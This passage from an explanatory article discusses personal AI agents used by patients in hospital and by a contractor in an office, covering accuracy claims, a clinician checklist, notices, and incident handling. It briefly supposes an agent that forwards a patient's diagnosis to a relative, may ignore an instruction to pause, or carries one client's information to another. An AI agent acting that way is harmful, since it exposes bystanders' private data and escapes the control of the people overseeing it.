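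Hospitals answer that user control doesn't make a tool accurate. Berceau says Epic has found that using the patient's chart makes "a pretty big difference" to accuracy and safety. Halamka and Cerrato's column for Mayo Clinic Platform, *Can Patients Trust Chatbots to Manage and Interpret Their Medical Data?*, warns that the tools consumer chatbots use to collect records are not always secure or accurate. Mayo Clinic's *Thinking about AI to diagnose symptoms?* cites a study in which AI missed about half of the emergencies.

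Neither side has shown that its tool leads to better care. Berceau gave no figures for Epic's finding. Gropper offers peer review of MAIA's published method as an alternative to clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a published method can still give wrong answers. He also says the 21st Century Cures Act prohibits the FDA from regulating medical decision support. This overstates the law, which exempts certain software that advises health professionals but doesn't extend this exemption to software that advises patients. His plan also requires doctors to treat the patient's AI as authoritative, but they have little reason to do so without test results.

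But an independent laboratory could validate patients' own agents by testing them on cases such as the overdue scan and the dye allergy and publishing the results. Until then, the hospital's assistant is probably the safer source on what the chart contains, while the patient's own agent is better placed to help her question the hospital, and the hospital can offer its assistant and still allow hers.

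### When a patient brings advice from AI

Staff already deal with the results of patients' AI use, whatever the policy on agents. At Mayo Clinic, the physician Paul Takahashi is glad when patients try to educate themselves, and the neurosurgeon Jamie Van Gompel considers it the physician's job to put AI's answers into context. Neither treats those answers as a diagnosis, and Takahashi points out that he couldn't say much about a painful hip without examining it.

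At Cedars-Sinai, Voskanian expected patients who used AI to come with unlikely fears and firm demands for tests. He was "very pleasantly surprised" that many came with better questions. One had learned that advice on the HPV vaccine depends on age and asked whether the vaccine made sense for them.

Few doctors seem to reject an AI's content outright. 吕 and colleagues report a survey by Fudan University in Shanghai in which 48% of doctors said they discuss the content further when it conflicts with their own view, 20% said they explain the difference in detail, and 2.67% said they simply reject it. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 75, so the sample may have been small. Doctors may also overstate their patience. Goldman reacts with "Then why are you here?" when patients want to check his recommendation with AI.

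The clinicians' habits, together with an intake template by Xie and colleagues, suggest a short procedure:

1. Find out who wrote the message. If it may have come from an agent, speak to the patient before relying on what it reports about her symptoms.
2. Ask to see the question as well as the answer, with the date and the records the AI used. Jordan Dale, a physician at Houston Methodist, told Benton that patients who got a different diagnosis from AI had sometimes left out part of their medication list.
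3. Sort the advice by risk. Discuss general lifestyle tips as usual, and send advice about drugs, diagnosis or monitoring to a clinician. Treat signs of an emergency, such as heart symptoms or suicidal thoughts, as an emergency.
4. Check the claim against the chart, an examination and clinical guidelines. If its origin is unclear, treat it as something the patient has reported.
5. Tell the patient which parts are right or wrong, and why. Robert Shpiner, a doctor at UCLA, is also willing to tell a patient that he hadn't thought of something and will look into it.
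6. For anything above low risk, record the claim, the decision and the reason for it, any preference of the patient's that mattered, and the agreed plan.

When the message about the antibiotic arrives, the nurse goes to the bed and learns that the agent wrote it. The agent had compared the blood results with its own transcript of the ward round. If the transcript has the wrong drug name, she can explain the mistake in a minute. If the chart shows the same conflict, she calls the doctor or pharmacist before the evening dose. Either way, she asks about the rash in person.

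If 40 agents each send one such message a day and each message takes five minutes, the procedure takes staff more than three hours a day. Xie and colleagues therefore reserve formal documentation for riskier advice, though nobody has tested their template in practice. They don't hold clinicians responsible for faults inside an AI tool the clinicians didn't choose, but they warn that ignoring a clearly safety-relevant claim could increase a clinician's legal risk.

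### Notices, enforcement and incidents

The hospital's notice should address people, because a sign addressed to agents looks like prompt injection. It could read: "You may use an AI assistant during your own care. Please tell staff, and pause it when they speak to another patient. If you need it because of a disability, talk to us." Patients should get the notice in a leaflet at admission, in a language they read, and see it again beside the bed. The leaflet could also include the advice in Mayo Clinic's *Can you trust AI for health advice?* to check AI's answers against trusted sources and discuss them with the care team.

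If the patient doesn't pause the agent, the nurse can ask her to do so, explain who is in the next bed, and offer to help with the phone. If she still refuses, the doctors can take Mrs Hall somewhere else to discuss the scan. This is inconvenient, but it protects Mrs Hall at once and doesn't require anyone to seize a phone. The hospital can ask a visitor who keeps recording to leave. If an agent misuses the portal, the hospital can suspend the agent's login and leave the patient's own account open. No sanction should delay treatment. Employees are subject to ordinary workplace discipline.

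Suppose the agent has already sent Mrs Hall's diagnosis to the patient's brother. The ward should first ask the patient to pause the agent and withdraw its permission to send updates, so that no more messages go out. Before anyone deletes anything, the patient should write down what the agent sent, when and to whom, since she may be the only one with a record of it. She can then ask her brother to delete the message and not pass it on, and ask the vendor to remove its copy.

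Meanwhile, the hospital's privacy officer preserves the portal's logs and works out whether the hospital broke HIPAA, for example because staff saw that the phone was recording and did nothing. If the law requires the hospital to notify Mrs Hall, the hospital must do so without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. It should tell her much sooner in any case, because her neighbour's family already knows. The ward should record whether the notice was missing, the nurse was too busy or the agent ignored an instruction to pause, since each needs a different remedy.

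### A contractor's agent in an office meeting

A firm hires a contractor to replace its payroll software, and she brings a personal agent to a planning meeting. During a discussion of sick pay, a manager mentions that an employee who isn't at the meeting is having cancer treatment, and the agent transcribes the remark. Next week the contractor will use the same agent at the office of one of the firm's competitors.

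Banning the agent does less harm in the office than on a ward, because the firm can send the contractor minutes, and she can take notes by hand or turn down the job. The US labour-law limits on recording bans don't protect independent contractors. Allowing the agent without rules is riskier than it looks, because it may carry information from one client to the next.

Registration also suits an office better than a hospital. The firm already has a contract with the contractor, so it can give her agent a separate account that expires when the work ends. A firm-supplied notetaker could replace the agent for most purposes, but not if she and the firm later disagree about what she promised to deliver.

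| Activity | In the project meeting | Elsewhere in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | Yes, if everyone agrees, with a pause for personnel matters because the absent employee can't object | No, because nearby conversations aren't part of her job |
| Reading files | The project folder only, because the job requires nothing else | The same folder, because moving to another desk doesn't change her job |
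| Sending requests | Drafts only, because a manager should approve changes to payroll | Drafts only, for the same reason |
| Dealing with staff | Through the contractor, because she is in the room | Labelled messages to the project team, because other staff might take them for the firm's instructions |
| Joining the network | Guest Wi-Fi, because taking notes requires nothing more | Guest Wi-Fi, with payroll systems open only to a computer the firm manages, because the firm can check that computer |

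The firm should put these rules in the contract, along with a ban on using its information for other clients, a deadline for reporting leaks and a duty to delete the agent's notes when the job ends. The firm can't easily verify the deletion, so the manager should avoid naming the sick employee while the agent is listening. The contractor should be able to keep a record of what she agreed to build, in case the firm disputes her invoice.
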